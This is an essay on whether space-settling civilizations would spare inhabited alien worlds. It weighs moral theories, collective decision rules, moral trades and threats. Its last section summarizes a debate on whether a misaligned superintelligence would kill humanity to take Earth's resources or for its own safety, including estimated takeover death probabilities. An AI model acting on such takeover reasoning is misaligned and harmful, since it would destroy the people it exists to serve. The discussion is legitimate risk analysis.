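Someone could object that the animals want to live, so even a builder who pities them should let them. The animals do strongly prefer to survive the next few minutes, but they prefer just as strongly not to be eaten, and leaving them alone satisfies neither preference. Nearly all the animals in a biosphere will also be dead within a few years whatever the builders do, so it is hard to identify who benefits from preserving it. The beneficiaries would mostly be animals that don't exist yet, and replacement would provide other animals, with better lives, in their place.

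### Worlds without minds

Kindness in Christiano's sense doesn't cover microbes, and people who want to protect them for other reasons disagree about what that involves. Carl Sagan wrote in *Cosmos* (1980) that if there is life on Mars, humans should do nothing with the planet, because it belongs to the Martians even if they are only microbes. The NASA scientist Christopher McKay argued in *Does Mars Have Rights?* (1990) that humans should instead change the planet to help any native life spread and diversify.

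The LessWrong commenter who said he has a moral obligation to bacteria belongs with the reformers. He wants all bacteria to survive, but he also wants them to "go vegan" and live on food equivalent to what they ate before.

Humans could take over a planet of microbes without a fight, and most people wouldn't think of terraforming it as killing anyone. The microbes' chances of being spared depend on how much people value their scientific interest, beauty or independent origin. Preserving a few kilometres of ground, or keeping some microbes in a sealed laboratory, might satisfy all of these concerns. Soares describes a similar outcome for a region of space full of self-copying material that resembles life but isn't conscious. Humans might keep some of it in museums and clear away the rest.

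In a more troubling version of this case, the towns' inhabitants build harbours, write books and ask for mercy but have no conscious experience. Soares finds it plausible that most advanced alien species are like this, and that humans would, on reflection, much prefer a universe with such creatures to an empty one. Carlsmith is unusually open to extending tolerance and respect to agents that may lack consciousness. He doubts that present concepts of consciousness can support the moral weight people put on them. He also applies a version of the golden rule, since aliens with their own theory of which minds matter might examine a human brain, fail to find the exact mechanism they were looking for, and conclude that humans don't matter.

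If humans did adopt a strict consciousness test, an error would be fatal to the towns' inhabitants, who might have no way to prove the builders wrong. The builders would lose so little by leaving the planet alone that even a small chance its inhabitants were conscious could justify doing so. This argument is strongest against turning the planet into something useless. It is weaker if the builders want to replace the inhabitants with creatures they know to be conscious.

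### Whether reflection would dissolve the concern

The discussion so far has assumed builders with roughly today's values. By the time ships reach other galaxies, their owners may have spent millions of years thinking about ethics, with much better minds. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that concern for existing beings would survive that much reflection. In the exchange under Soares's post, he said he would more likely than not end up with no special regard for "systems that happened to have been alive in 2022". He expected to care instead about all the minds that could exist, including ones that seemed more worthy of consideration.

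Christiano took this to mean that people who thought for long enough would want to destroy existing creatures and replace them with something better. He regarded it as an empirical claim about humans, and he didn't believe humanity would collectively stamp out 99% of its kindness in this way. He also thought an ordinary person would be sceptical of the claim.

Even if 99% of the concern were lost, enough would remain to spare the towns. Christiano's millionth would shrink to one part in 100 million, still 200 times the share needed to leave every inhabited planet its light if one star in ten has life. It matters more whether reflection would turn the remaining concern towards something else.

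Habryka had that sort of change in mind, and he thought Christiano's summary made it sound too much like cold calculation. He suggested that people might come to see "agent", "existing" and "preferences" as confused ideas, much as they now see the gods. Someone from a pre-modern society might find it harsh that later generations do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow, but those generations do nothing because they no longer believe these beings exist, not because they are cruel. Habryka said he doesn't know what it means for a rat to want something, and that his concern for rats might turn into concern for some ideal of a rat that isn't much like a real one. He expected the outcome to depend chaotically on where each mind started.

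The comparison with gods fits some aliens better than others. People stopped making offerings to rain spirits because they learned that the spirits didn't exist. The builders won't learn that the towns don't exist, and the inhabitants can say that they don't want to die. To dismiss this plea, the builders would have to decide that it isn't important evidence of what the inhabitants want. It is easier to imagine them dismissing what rats seem to want, and easier still with microbes. Habryka's argument is therefore stronger for biospheres than for civilizations.

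Greenblatt disagreed with Habryka for a different reason. On reflection, he might want to "wink out" copies of himself to free resources for better uses, but partly because his present self would consent to that. He didn't think he would want to end the lives of people who preferred to go on living, and he expected most humans to agree after reflection. Another commenter suspected that his own ideal values would favour a universe without biological humans, because the matter in their bodies could run vast numbers of computations. Greenblatt replied with a question about aliens. If humans met aliens who wanted to stay on their planet and not become computing material, would humans really do something to them that was as bad, by the aliens' standards, as killing them? One participant thought humans might well upload the aliens against their will, because the same matter could then support vastly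 more aliens or humans.

Two other commenters argued that kind minds could keep their kindness from being distorted. One thought that minds wouldn't carry their reflection through if they foresaw a horrifying result, so anyone who starts out caring a little will steer towards something recognizably kind. The other pointed out that a nice person isn't trying to be as nice as possible, so she needn't take niceness to an extreme where it might go wrong. But someone whose values change gradually may approve of every step and never find the change horrifying. Soares fears that this could happen to aliens as humans grant their wishes.

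The best available evidence about where reflection leads comes from professional philosophers. In a survey of about 1,800 philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, only around 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their results. About 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which gives a central place to duties and rules, and about 37% towards virtue ethics. Consequentialists also disagree about whether merely possible beings matter as much as existing ones. So far there is no sign that reflection makes everyone want to replace living beings, though a career in philosophy is very short compared with a million years.

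Greenblatt adds that the answer may not depend entirely on what people conclude after reflection. He expects many people to make deals or binding commitments before they finish thinking, though he suspects this is unwise. A promise to leave inhabited planets alone could then remain in force after the feelings that led to it have faded.

### Replacing the living with something better

Philosophers have argued about replacement for decades, mostly when discussing farm animals. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Peter Singer suggested that an animal with no sense of its own future is replaceable, meaning that killing it painlessly may not be wrong if an equally happy animal that would not otherwise have lived takes its place. Singer thought this didn't apply to beings with plans and hopes for the future, because killing them frustrates those preferences. By this standard, it would be wrong for the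 builders to replace the townsfolk, but perhaps not the fish in the harbour.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in a 1980 review that the distinction doesn't hold. If morality consists in satisfying as many preferences as possible, then new people whose preferences are satisfied can make up for the frustrated preferences of those who died. Protecting the townsfolk requires a further claim, such as that creating and satisfying a new preference doesn't cancel the harm of frustrating an old one. Singer later explored that answer.

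Carlsmith makes the same point about utilitarianism in general. Critics often object that negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, implies we should kill everyone. He notes that classical utilitarianism has the same problem, because human bodies are an inefficient way of turning matter and energy into happiness.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain how large the gap in efficiency could be. They use "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets superhuman amounts of well-being from the resources it uses. Digital minds could qualify by needing much less energy than a human body, thinking thousands of times faster, feeling pleasures no human brain can produce, or having desires that are very easy to satisfy. In one of their illustrations, the energy that supports a human for one month could support ten digital minds for a year, which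 is 120 times as much life from the same energy, before counting any gain in speed or happiness.

Now suppose the owner of the ships is an impartial maximizer, who wants the most happiness overall and gives no special weight to beings that already exist. The planet's light is L, the towns get an amount of happiness wL from it, and digital minds with equally happy lives could get 120wL. Leaving the light to the towns therefore loses her 119wL. A smaller L makes her loss smaller but never turns it into a gain, so she replaces the towns however little light they use. A small enough loss would make sparing the towns worthwhile for other owners, but not for her, because the happiness she gives up and the happiness she gets shrink together.

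She might still spare the towns out of curiosity, because she is unsure how to measure their happiness, or because destroying them is irreversible. But these are reasons to study the towns or to delay, and they may stop applying.

Some philosophers reject the trade itself. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If he is right, the digital minds' happiness gives the owner no reason to create them, so it can't justify killing anyone. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* similarly says that we should probably create super-beneficiaries if adding happy people to the world is good, but that the answer is less clear if it isn't.

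G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing Conservatism*, defended a different reason for keeping what exists. He argued that people rightly want to hold on to valuable things even when they could replace them with something more valuable. Someone who loves an old college, for example, doesn't want to exchange it for a slightly better one. Cohen claimed only that existing value has some extra weight, not that it always outweighs the value of a replacement. His view is very close to what premise 5 requires, and unlike kindness towards agents, it could also cover a forest or a planet of unusual microbes.

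The table shows what several moral views imply if followed consistently. The middle column shows how much the builders would have to give up under each view.

| Moral view | To keep the towns alive | A biosphere full of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule against killing | Any amount | Leave it, unless the rule doesn't cover animals |
| Respect for boundaries | A substantial amount, unless the towns are committing atrocities | Unclear, because it is hard to say what belongs to animals |
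| Kindness towards existing agents | A small amount | Help the animals alive now |
| Cohen's regard for existing value | A small amount or more | Keep it, perhaps with changes |
| Concern only for the welfare of existing beings | A small amount, with reforms that benefit them | Help the animals alive now |
| Impartial maximizing of happiness | Nothing, unless no better use exists | Replace it |
| Minimizing suffering | Nothing, if their lives contain suffering | End it |

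Most of these views support keeping the towns alive if the sacrifice is small enough, and only the last two support destroying them however small the gain. Fewer support leaving the towns alone. Someone who cares about the welfare of existing beings has strong reason to cure the inhabitants' diseases and perhaps to change their politics, whether or not the inhabitants ask.

### A reserved share

An impartial maximizer and a person who wants to protect the living could both get most of what they want by compromising. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all of the future's resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries 99.99%. By total utilitarian standards, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. By ordinary human standards, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because 0.01%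 of such wealth would still be far more than humanity has today. Both sides therefore have reason to accept a lower chance of getting everything in return for a higher chance of the split.

*Super-beneficiaries*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests why the two sides may have less to argue about than expected. Views based on duties and rights are usually insensitive to scale, and people who hold them may not care much how anyone uses distant galaxies. They can let the maximizers have nearly all the stars, provided that nobody kills the inhabitants of the few stars they care about.

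Shulman and Bostrom propose this division for humans, but it could also protect aliens. If one star in ten has life, a 0.01% share is more than 300 times what it takes to leave every inhabited planet its light and matter. If there is only one inhabited system per galaxy, the share would easily be enough to spare each whole system and a 100-light-year reserve around it. It would not be enough to spare whole systems if one star in ten had life. Nor would it be enough to spare everything an alien civilization might one day have settled.

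An owner who was certain that she should maximize impartially, and who had all the power, would still refuse the split. With 2 × 10²¹ stars in reach, 0.01% amounts to two million galaxies, and she would see a better use for every star in them. Shulman and Bostrom accept the split because one's own moral view may be wrong, other people hold different views, and cooperation and political realism favour compromise. A person who gives even modest weight to the possibility that killing the townsfolk is a terrible wrong has a reason to set aside the tiny share that avoids it.

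Somebody also has to control the reserve. The humans in Shulman and Bostrom's example can decide what to do with their 0.01%, but the people in the towns don't know that the ships exist, so somebody else would have to hold their share for them. If those trustees could spend it however they thought best for the towns, they could use it to teach the meaning of friendship. To leave the towns alone, the builders would have to give the inhabitants the planet outright, or require the trustees to stay out until somebody invited them in.

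## How minority concern fares in collective decisions

So far, one person has owned all the ships. Premise 6 concerns decisions shared by many people, of whom perhaps only a few care about the towns. Suppose ten billion people own the reachable universe in equal shares, so that each has two galaxies, or about 200 billion stars. Someone proposes reserving twenty galaxies, a billionth of the total, for the inhabitants of the towns and their descendants.

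The outcome depends on how concern is spread among the owners and on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns their preferences into one decision. In an even society, everyone would give up as much as a millionth of their wealth for the reserve. In a lopsided society, one person in a hundred would give up as much as a ten-thousandth, and the other 99 would give up nothing. Total concern is the same in both, because the owners together would give up as much as a millionth of all resources, a thousand times what the reserve requires.

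### Four ways to decide

Suppose the owners vote on whether everyone should give up a billionth of their property for the reserve. In the even society, this is a thousandth of what each voter would be willing to give up, so everyone votes yes. In the lopsided society, 99% of the voters would lose something for a result they don't value, so they vote no, and they would do the same if the reserve took only a single star. A majority vote on one question doesn't measure how much people care, so 49% who care intensely lose to 51% who would slightly prefer to keep their stars.

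Real voters may be less strict, because one vote among ten billion almost never changes the result. An indifferent person can vote for the reserve just because it sounds decent. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought warns that democratic decisions can reward people for signalling allegiance to a social group. Such signalling would help the towns if sparing aliens were fashionable, but hurt them if people associated it with a rival party.

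A weighted sum adds up everyone's gains and losses, counting strong preferences more than weak ones. If willingness to pay measures strength, the reserve is worth a millionth of all resources and takes a billionth, so both societies create it. But the result depends on the measure. Suppose each person scores her favourite option 1 and her least favourite 0, so that everybody has an equal say. With only two options, the 99 who don't care score 1 for keeping their stars and 0 for the reserve, and the sum matches a majority vote. To show how little they have at stake, the scale would have to cover whole futures, so that losing a billionth of their stars hardly changed their scores.

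If resources are divided, each owner does what she likes with her own galaxies and can trade with the others. The altruists in the lopsided society own a hundredth of everything, so the reserve would take only a ten-millionth of their property. They can set it aside without convincing anyone else that the towns matter.

This works only if some of the owners are altruists. If ten people chosen at random from the lopsided society held all the power, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of them cared about the towns. With a thousand owners, at least one almost certainly would. Property also has to be safe from the majority. Forethought points out that a majority can ban things that only a minority especially values, citing rich countries' laws against psychedelic drugs. A frightened majority could likewise order the destruction of towns around a star that altruists own.

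A veto protects whatever would happen by default, so its effect depends on what people can block. If anyone can block the destruction of an inhabited planet, one caring person among ten billion is enough to save it, however much the others lose. But the lopsided society never creates the reserve if anyone can block the levy. Vetoes would also stop many other projects, because somebody will object to almost any use of a galaxy, if only in the hope of being paid to withdraw the objection.

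| Rule | Even society | Lopsided society |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on an equal levy | Creates the reserve | Rejects it at any price above zero |
| Sum weighted by willingness to pay | Creates the reserve | Creates the reserve |
| Division of resources, with trade | Creates it if the owners pool their money | Creates it if the altruists pool their money |
| Anyone can block destruction | The towns survive at any price | The towns survive at any price |
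| Anyone can block the levy | Creates the reserve | Rejects it |

### Paying for twenty galaxies

The twenty galaxies are worth as much as ten people own. An owner in the even society couldn't buy them alone even if she gave up everything, and she is willing to give up only a millionth of what she has. But a levy on all ten billion owners would take a billionth from each, which is a two-hundredth of a cent for someone with $50,000.

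Christiano (2020) describes this situation in *Moral public goods*. A public good benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, and a moral public good is one they want for moral reasons. He imagines a kingdom with a thousand rich nobles and a million peasants. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares about herself as much as about all the peasants together, or a million times as much as about any one of them. For her, giving a dollar to a peasant is a hundredth as good as keeping it, so no noble gives voluntarily. But if all the nobles pay the same tax, each dollar she loses sends $1,000 to the peasants, which she values ten times as much as her dollar, so every noble supports the tax.

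One commenter doubted that this happens much in practice, because it requires people who are generous enough to support redistribution but not generous enough ever to make a gift. That doubt is reasonable for nobles and peasants but weaker for the reserve, because anyone who would give up more than a billionth of her wealth has reason to support the levy, and nobody can afford to buy the reserve alone.

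Another commenter thought that people give to charity mostly to be seen as good, even if only by themselves. If they really wanted to end poverty, he argued, they would put more effort into coordinating with each other. If concern for aliens is similar, an owner may spare the inhabited planets in her own two galaxies to avoid doing harm herself, but give up nothing to save the others. In the lopsided society, 99% of inhabited planets would then depend on owners who don't care.

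In a larger example from Forethought, ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, and each has the same preferences as the ruler who spent none of that sum on flourishing civilizations. If they don't coordinate, each person spends $400 of her $10,000 on comforts and the rest on copies of herself. If they agree to contribute equally, each dollar she gives is matched by everyone else, so $10 billion goes to civilizations. That is worth 0.05 to her, while a dollar spent on copies is worth 0.025. She therefore spends only $100 on comforts and nothing on copies, and $99 trillion in total goes to civilizations. With fewer than five billion people, each dollar given would add too little to the shared fund for anyone to prefer it to copies.

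A levy helps the towns only if enough people want to spend it on sparing them. People who want as many new civilizations as possible may want to use the towns' star for one. Forethought even gives huge nature preserves in space as an example of something worthless that people might coordinate to create.

Without a levy, each owner does best if the others pay. One possible solution is an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign. If everyone has to sign, nobody can benefit without paying, but a single refusal cancels the contract. Even if each of ten billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, through error or spite, the chance that everyone would sign would be about one in 22,000.

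If the contract needs only 90% of the altruists to sign, each can hope that enough others will. Forethought models a deal among 100 million people in which each signatory pays $1 and would gain $900 worth of value if the deal succeeded. The lopsided society has the same number of altruists, and if 90% must sign to fund the reserve, each signatory likewise pays a 900th of what she would be willing to pay. Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001%. Its equation seems to give about 0.1%, but either way the deal almost always fails, although every altruist wants it to succeed.

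This model assumes that each person considers only what her own signature would change. An altruist who sets aside a fixed share of her income for others would contribute anyway. An altruist who accepts what Forethought calls evidential cooperation in large worlds might also contribute. She regards her choice as evidence of what people who reason like her will choose, perhaps including beings in places she can never reach. If she refuses to pay, she should expect them to refuse too, so she has no reason to hope to benefit from their contributions without making her own. It is unclear how many people would accept this reasoning or act on it.

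Better technology may not solve the problem, and could create new ways to avoid paying. An owner who expects someone to organise a contract could alter her own mind so that she no longer cares about aliens. The organisers would leave her out, since she would refuse to pay, and the reserve she used to want would be created without her contribution. If all the altruists did this, nobody would pay. The organisers could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever cared, but then each side would race to commit first.

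For these reasons, Forethought favours keeping a government that can tax people for public goods. Christiano likewise calls coercion "an active ingredient" in feeding the hungry. But taxes work better in the even society, where everyone would vote for them. In the lopsided society, the altruists may each wait for the others to fund the reserve, and then lose a vote to tax everyone for it because nobody else cares.

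This problem mostly affects expensive kinds of sparing. Leaving the towns their own star system requires someone to give up one star, which is one part in 200 billion of a single owner's wealth. Even if every galaxy had one inhabited system, an owner could replace all 20 billion stars with a tenth of her wealth. The altruists need a levy to give the towns room to expand or to compensate everyone for a long delay, but any one of them could pay to leave the towns where they are.

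### Buying out the owner

In the lopsided society, the towns' star will probably belong to someone who doesn't care about them. An altruist can offer the owner another star in exchange for leaving this one alone. This is a moral trade, which Ord (2015) defines as a trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria cares mostly about animals and Paul mostly about poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he becomes a vegetarian, and both think the world is better for it.

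Forethought is optimistic about such deals. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, and improving it takes few resources, the minority who do care should be able to trade for large improvements. The towns look like an even better case, because their owner loses one star while the altruists can offer her thousands.

But she may not sell for the price of one star. The altruists would pay up to a millionth of all resources, or 20,000 galaxies, and buying a different system wouldn't save these towns. If the owner knows this, she can hold out for far more than the star is worth. Ord notes that people can lose much of the possible gain from a moral trade through the way they bargain. She might demand more than the altruists have, or wrongly assume their last offer is a bluff. With one inhabited system in each galaxy, they could pay an average of 100,000 stars per system.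 If every owner demanded more than that, some inhabited planets would go unprotected.

The altruists can avoid much of this by making the deal early. Forethought mostly considers bargaining before widespread space settlement, over claims to resources that nobody has reached yet. No one knows then whose galaxies contain inhabited systems. The owners could agree that anyone who finds an inhabited system will leave it alone and receive an empty one in return. Almost all of them would expect to own mostly empty systems, so a small payment should secure their agreement. Once ships arrive, the owner of an inhabited system has a monopoly and a strong incentive to use it. A compulsory purchase law could limit what she can charge, but people would have to pass that law by some collective rule too.

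The payments can also tempt people to do harm. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. An owner who had meant to go around the towns could likewise announce plans to take their planet apart. The altruists would have to judge what she would have done without the payment, and Ord thinks contract law can do little to help. He expects the damage to be limited, since people who thought their offers were making things worse would stop making them. That seems right about a general policy of paying, but it is less certain when refusing a particular owner might mean the death of a town.

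### Threats against the towns

The owner who holds out at least has a use for the star, but someone else might threaten the towns only because she knows that others care about them. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her some of his resources. In the lopsided society, an owner could threaten to torture the townsfolk unless the altruists hand over a galaxy.

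If nobody cared about the towns, the builders might destroy them in passing, but no one would gain anything by making their inhabitants suffer. Once people know that altruists will pay to protect the inhabitants, they can extort the altruists by threatening to harm them. Forethought thinks that, for the same expense, threatening a specific harm usually gives more leverage than threatening to destroy something good. The altruists are also less likely to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their wealth to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

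Threats that people do carry out could be much worse. Forethought supposes these threats take up 1% of all resources. If good and bad things count equally, this lowers the value of the future by at most 2 percentage points. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the future as a whole becomes worse than nothing. On the second view, the altruists might prefer a future in which the builders killed the townsfolk quickly to one with a high risk of torture.

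The altruists could refuse ever to give in to threats, which would remove the motive for threatening the towns if everyone believed them. But they may have trouble convincing anyone after showing how much they will give up for aliens. They could also adopt a harmless extra goal, as the researcher Tobias Baumann proposes, so that anyone who wants leverage will threaten that goal instead of the aliens. A law against extortion would be simpler, and most countries have one. But Forethought notes that existing laws don't rule out every threat of this kind, and suspects that drawing the line objectively may be very hard. Public research on the subject is scarce, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely.

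Most people dislike extortion, whatever they think of aliens, so a majority might vote to ban it even in the lopsided society. The towns have better prospects in such a vote than in one on whether to spare them. The 99% who won't give up a star for the towns still have reason to outlaw extortion, since someone could one day use it against them.

### One person is enough to destroy them

Even if the owners agree to spare the towns and the altruists pay everyone promptly, one person with one ship could still destroy the towns. If each of the ten billion owners had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of trying, about ten would try every century, and the towns would survive only if every attempt failed.

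Protection can fail if even a few people are willing to help someone get around it, as happened at North Sentinel Island. John Chau got past the Indian patrols by paying a few fishermen to take him there at night.

Ord suggests that people could enforce a moral trade by checking on each other, agreeing on penalties, or placing money in escrow, where a third party holds it and they lose it if they break the deal. Suppose the owner of the towns' star deposits 1,000 stars and could gain one star by taking the towns apart. She will lose on average by cheating if the chance of discovery is more than one in a thousand. Forethought expects advanced AI to make contracts far more reliable than they are now.

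But a contract would not stop someone who refuses to accept it or doesn't care about the penalty. Someone who hates the towns might gladly forfeit 1,000 stars to destroy them. The altruists could sue her afterwards, but that would not bring the inhabitants back. The towns therefore need guards as well as buyers. A guard that watches the inhabitants could also watch for intruders, but stopping a determined attacker might take far more power, especially if she can use the energy of two galaxies and launches many ships at once.

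Every altruist benefits from the guards no matter who pays for them, so each again has a reason to let the others pay. The guards also need authority over owners who never agreed to the deal. In practice this probably requires something like a government, and the altruists then have to rely on it not to turn against the towns when the majority does.

### Parliaments of moral views

Philosophers have designed a procedure that gives small minorities more influence than a majority vote does, although they meant it for individual decisions. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea of Bostrom's. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide.

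If the option with the most votes always won, a theory with 51 of the 100 delegates would determine every decision. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord propose proportional chances voting, in which an option with 1% of the votes has a 1% chance of winning. The delegates can make deals before voting. In one example, Kira is choosing her dinner. The 40 delegates who count only human welfare want her to have the pork pie, and 30 who care about pigs but not clams want the linguine with clams. Another 20 object only to pork. The last 10 care about all animals and accept only the lentil curry. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win because it is the only dish nobody strongly objects to.

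The same kind of bargaining could save the towns. Suppose 99 of the 100 delegates want the whole star and one wants to leave it alone. Without a deal, the 99 have a 1% chance of getting nothing, an average loss of a hundredth of a star. If they agree to leave the planet its sunlight, they lose only one part in 2.2 billion of the star's light. Both sides gain from this deal, which for her raises the towns' chance of survival from 1% to certainty. By the same arithmetic, five objectors among ten billion voters would be enough, or about 30,000 if the builders also want the planet's matter.

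The objectors would get much less than they want if they were asking for room to expand. With 1% of the votes on the twenty-galaxy reserve, they could bargain for up to a fifth of one galaxy, which is still about 20 billion stars.

Newberry and Ord don't want an option that almost everyone rejects to win by luck. They therefore have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but then the option with the most votes wins. This works because the delegates are imaginary and never find out that there is no lottery. Real voters soon would, and the majority would then stop making offers to the minority, so a real society would have to hold the lottery and accept the results. The lottery would also give influence to minorities who want to hurt aliens. If 1% of voters wanted alien towns burned, everyone else would have reason to offer them something to change their votes.

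The altruists would not need a lottery if they traded votes on different questions. Ord points out that a senator or small party with the deciding votes often supports the government's main bills in exchange for the one policy it cares about most. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites also helped supporters of major and minor candidates swap votes across states, so that each vote was cast where it would do the most good. A 1% bloc that cared mainly about aliens could offer its votes on taxes or schools to whichever side needed them. This would work best when the rest of society was almost evenly divided.

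Vote trading requires people to settle several questions together. If they hold a separate vote on every inhabited star, the altruists can lose each one by 99 to 1. Newberry and Ord note that separate decisions can leave every moral view worse off than some other series of decisions would have. Deciding everything at once avoids this but may be too complicated to manage. A single early agreement that covers all inhabited planets, along with other things people want, would probably be safer for the towns than millions of separate votes.

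Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* discusses a simpler approach, in which a donor who is unsure which moral theory is right splits her money among the charities the theories recommend, in proportion to how likely she thinks each theory is. The paper reports that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. Applied to a whole society, this approach resembles the division of resources. A view held by 1% of people gets 1% of the stars, easily enough for the towns.

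*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* tentatively concludes that bargaining does worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Expected choiceworthiness is a weighted sum of how good an option is according to each moral theory. This sum counts intense concern fully, even when it comes from a small minority. But as Newberry and Ord point out, it can also let a theory that almost nobody believes determine the decision, because the stakes would be enormous if that theory were true. A few people who thought alien life was infinitely precious, or infinitely evil, could then decide the fate of every galaxy.

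If resources are divided, nobody can use more than she owns, however strongly she feels. The altruists therefore can't take everyone else's galaxies for the aliens. But the division does much less to restrain someone who wants the aliens' towns destroyed, because she owns two galaxies and would need only one ship to do it.

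## The parallel case: would a slightly kind AI spare humans?

Most of the 2023 exchange between Soares and Christiano was about a case where humans live in the towns and the ships belong to a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than all of humanity together. Earth, like the second planet, is a tiny part of the universe, so this case also depends on whether the powerful side would care enough to give up very little.

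### Death as a by-product

The indifferent AI in Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* would kill everyone without any desire to. It could burn the biosphere for fuel, or take the Sun's light and let Earth freeze. Soares points out that it could do this as well as mine asteroids, which people sometimes suggest it would do instead. Its only consideration would be whether the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to collect.

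He adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take humans apart than to watch them forever.

Someone might object that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that people still can't turn a cow's matter into anything more useful to them than a cow, and that the number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because somebody likes them. Likewise, an AI that liked humans more than anything else it could make from their atoms wouldn't kill them. But Soares believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely.

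Christiano agreed in his reply that an AI with no concern for humans and no other reason to hold back would probably kill people for their resources, but he thought such complete indifference unlikely. He estimated that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he expected people would spend much more than that on treating fictional characters well or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

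He also doubted that a powerful AI would need to kill people for its own safety. He thought even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the risk of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter calculated that running several superintelligent police for every human would take little energy compared with what the human's own body uses.

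Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mostly for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with each other might need to grow as fast as possible. A fairly weak AI might have to kill many people to win power. An AI might dislike humans, or want Earth in particular for a giant data centre. Soares expected a single AI to get so far ahead that fights over resources would be short.

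### The case for a trillionth

Christiano's main argument starts from his estimate that humans would spend over a millionth of their resources on weak agents. If an AI would spend less than a trillionth, it would be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we have observed. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% sure that an AI would spend that little, and asked what could justify their confidence.

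He also thinks that a mind with many different preferences is likely to have a little kindness among them. Suppose a mind has a thousand equal parts, each with its own goals and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. If the parts develop independently, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they all develop together, the chance is still one in a thousand. The argument is therefore stronger for minds with many independent goals than for minds with a single goal. It also assumes that a kind part gets to use its own share of the resources, as the altruists do when people divide the galaxies.

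Christiano answered several objections:

- Nobody knows how to align an AI. But evolution made no deliberate effort to make humans kind either.
- Humans may be picking out kindness because they happen to have it, like someone who shoots at a barn and then draws a target around the hole. Christiano accepts that this would be a good objection to predicting that AIs will like art. But any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether it will kill them, however kind the species is.
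- Human kindness may be a side effect of attachment to babies and relatives. But developers select AIs for doing what people like and for seeming kind, which could have similar side effects.
- Kindness may be very rare among possible minds. Christiano considers this a guess, and thinks one real example is better evidence.

Yudkowsky listed about ten features of human history that might explain why people became kind, such as trading favours, living among allies and using empathy to understand others. Christiano reads the list as an argument that an AI would be unlikely to have the same combination, but he draws the opposite conclusion from it. If each feature adds some kindness, other minds probably have different features that do the same. The total of ten independent influences of similar size varies only about a third as much, relative to its average, as a single influence does. So a long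 list makes it less likely that humans are a rare exception.

He did find one argument for a difference compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were fairly stupid and had little time to remove their kindness once they became clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. But this would remove kindness only if kindness was a disadvantage during training.

How much an AI cares also affects what happens to people. An AI willing to give up a billionth of everything could wait five years, like the owner of the ships, but one willing to give up only a trillionth could wait less than two days. This fits Christiano's remark that the difference between living people and stored copies matters for an AI with a trillionth of kindness, but people wouldn't have to die at all if it had a billionth.

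### Ways of caring that go wrong

Soares answered that an AI could care about weak agents in many ways, and that few of those ways would leave humans well off. For example, it might devote a trillionth of its resources to granting people's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive their wishes. If it wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. He made a similar point about humans who teach fledgling aliens about friendship.

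After publishing their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares returned to this question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement. They argue that an AI with all human values at a low weight would eventually use a small share of the universe to make humans happy, but an AI with only a few human-like values would not. For example, it might have something like curiosity and a love of conservation, and preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself.

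Yudkowsky and Soares compare a slightly kind AI to people who love nature. Such people might still get rid of agonizing parasites, because their wish to preserve nature is mixed with other wishes. Even if an AI spent a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", Yudkowsky and Soares expect its other preferences to distort the result. It might give people a small world that satisfied their wishes for revenge as well as love, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. These are only illustrations, and they expect that a real AI would probably never start down such a path.

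The examples cast doubt on whether slight kindness would give people a good future, but humans are still alive in several of them. Christiano thought it misleading to suggest that only a very rare form of caring would avoid killing those it was meant to help. Another commenter pointed out that the human wish not to die is simple and deep-rooted, so an AI that tracked human preferences at all should pick it up. The commenter also observed that people work hard to protect endangered species but do almost nothing for the individual animals.

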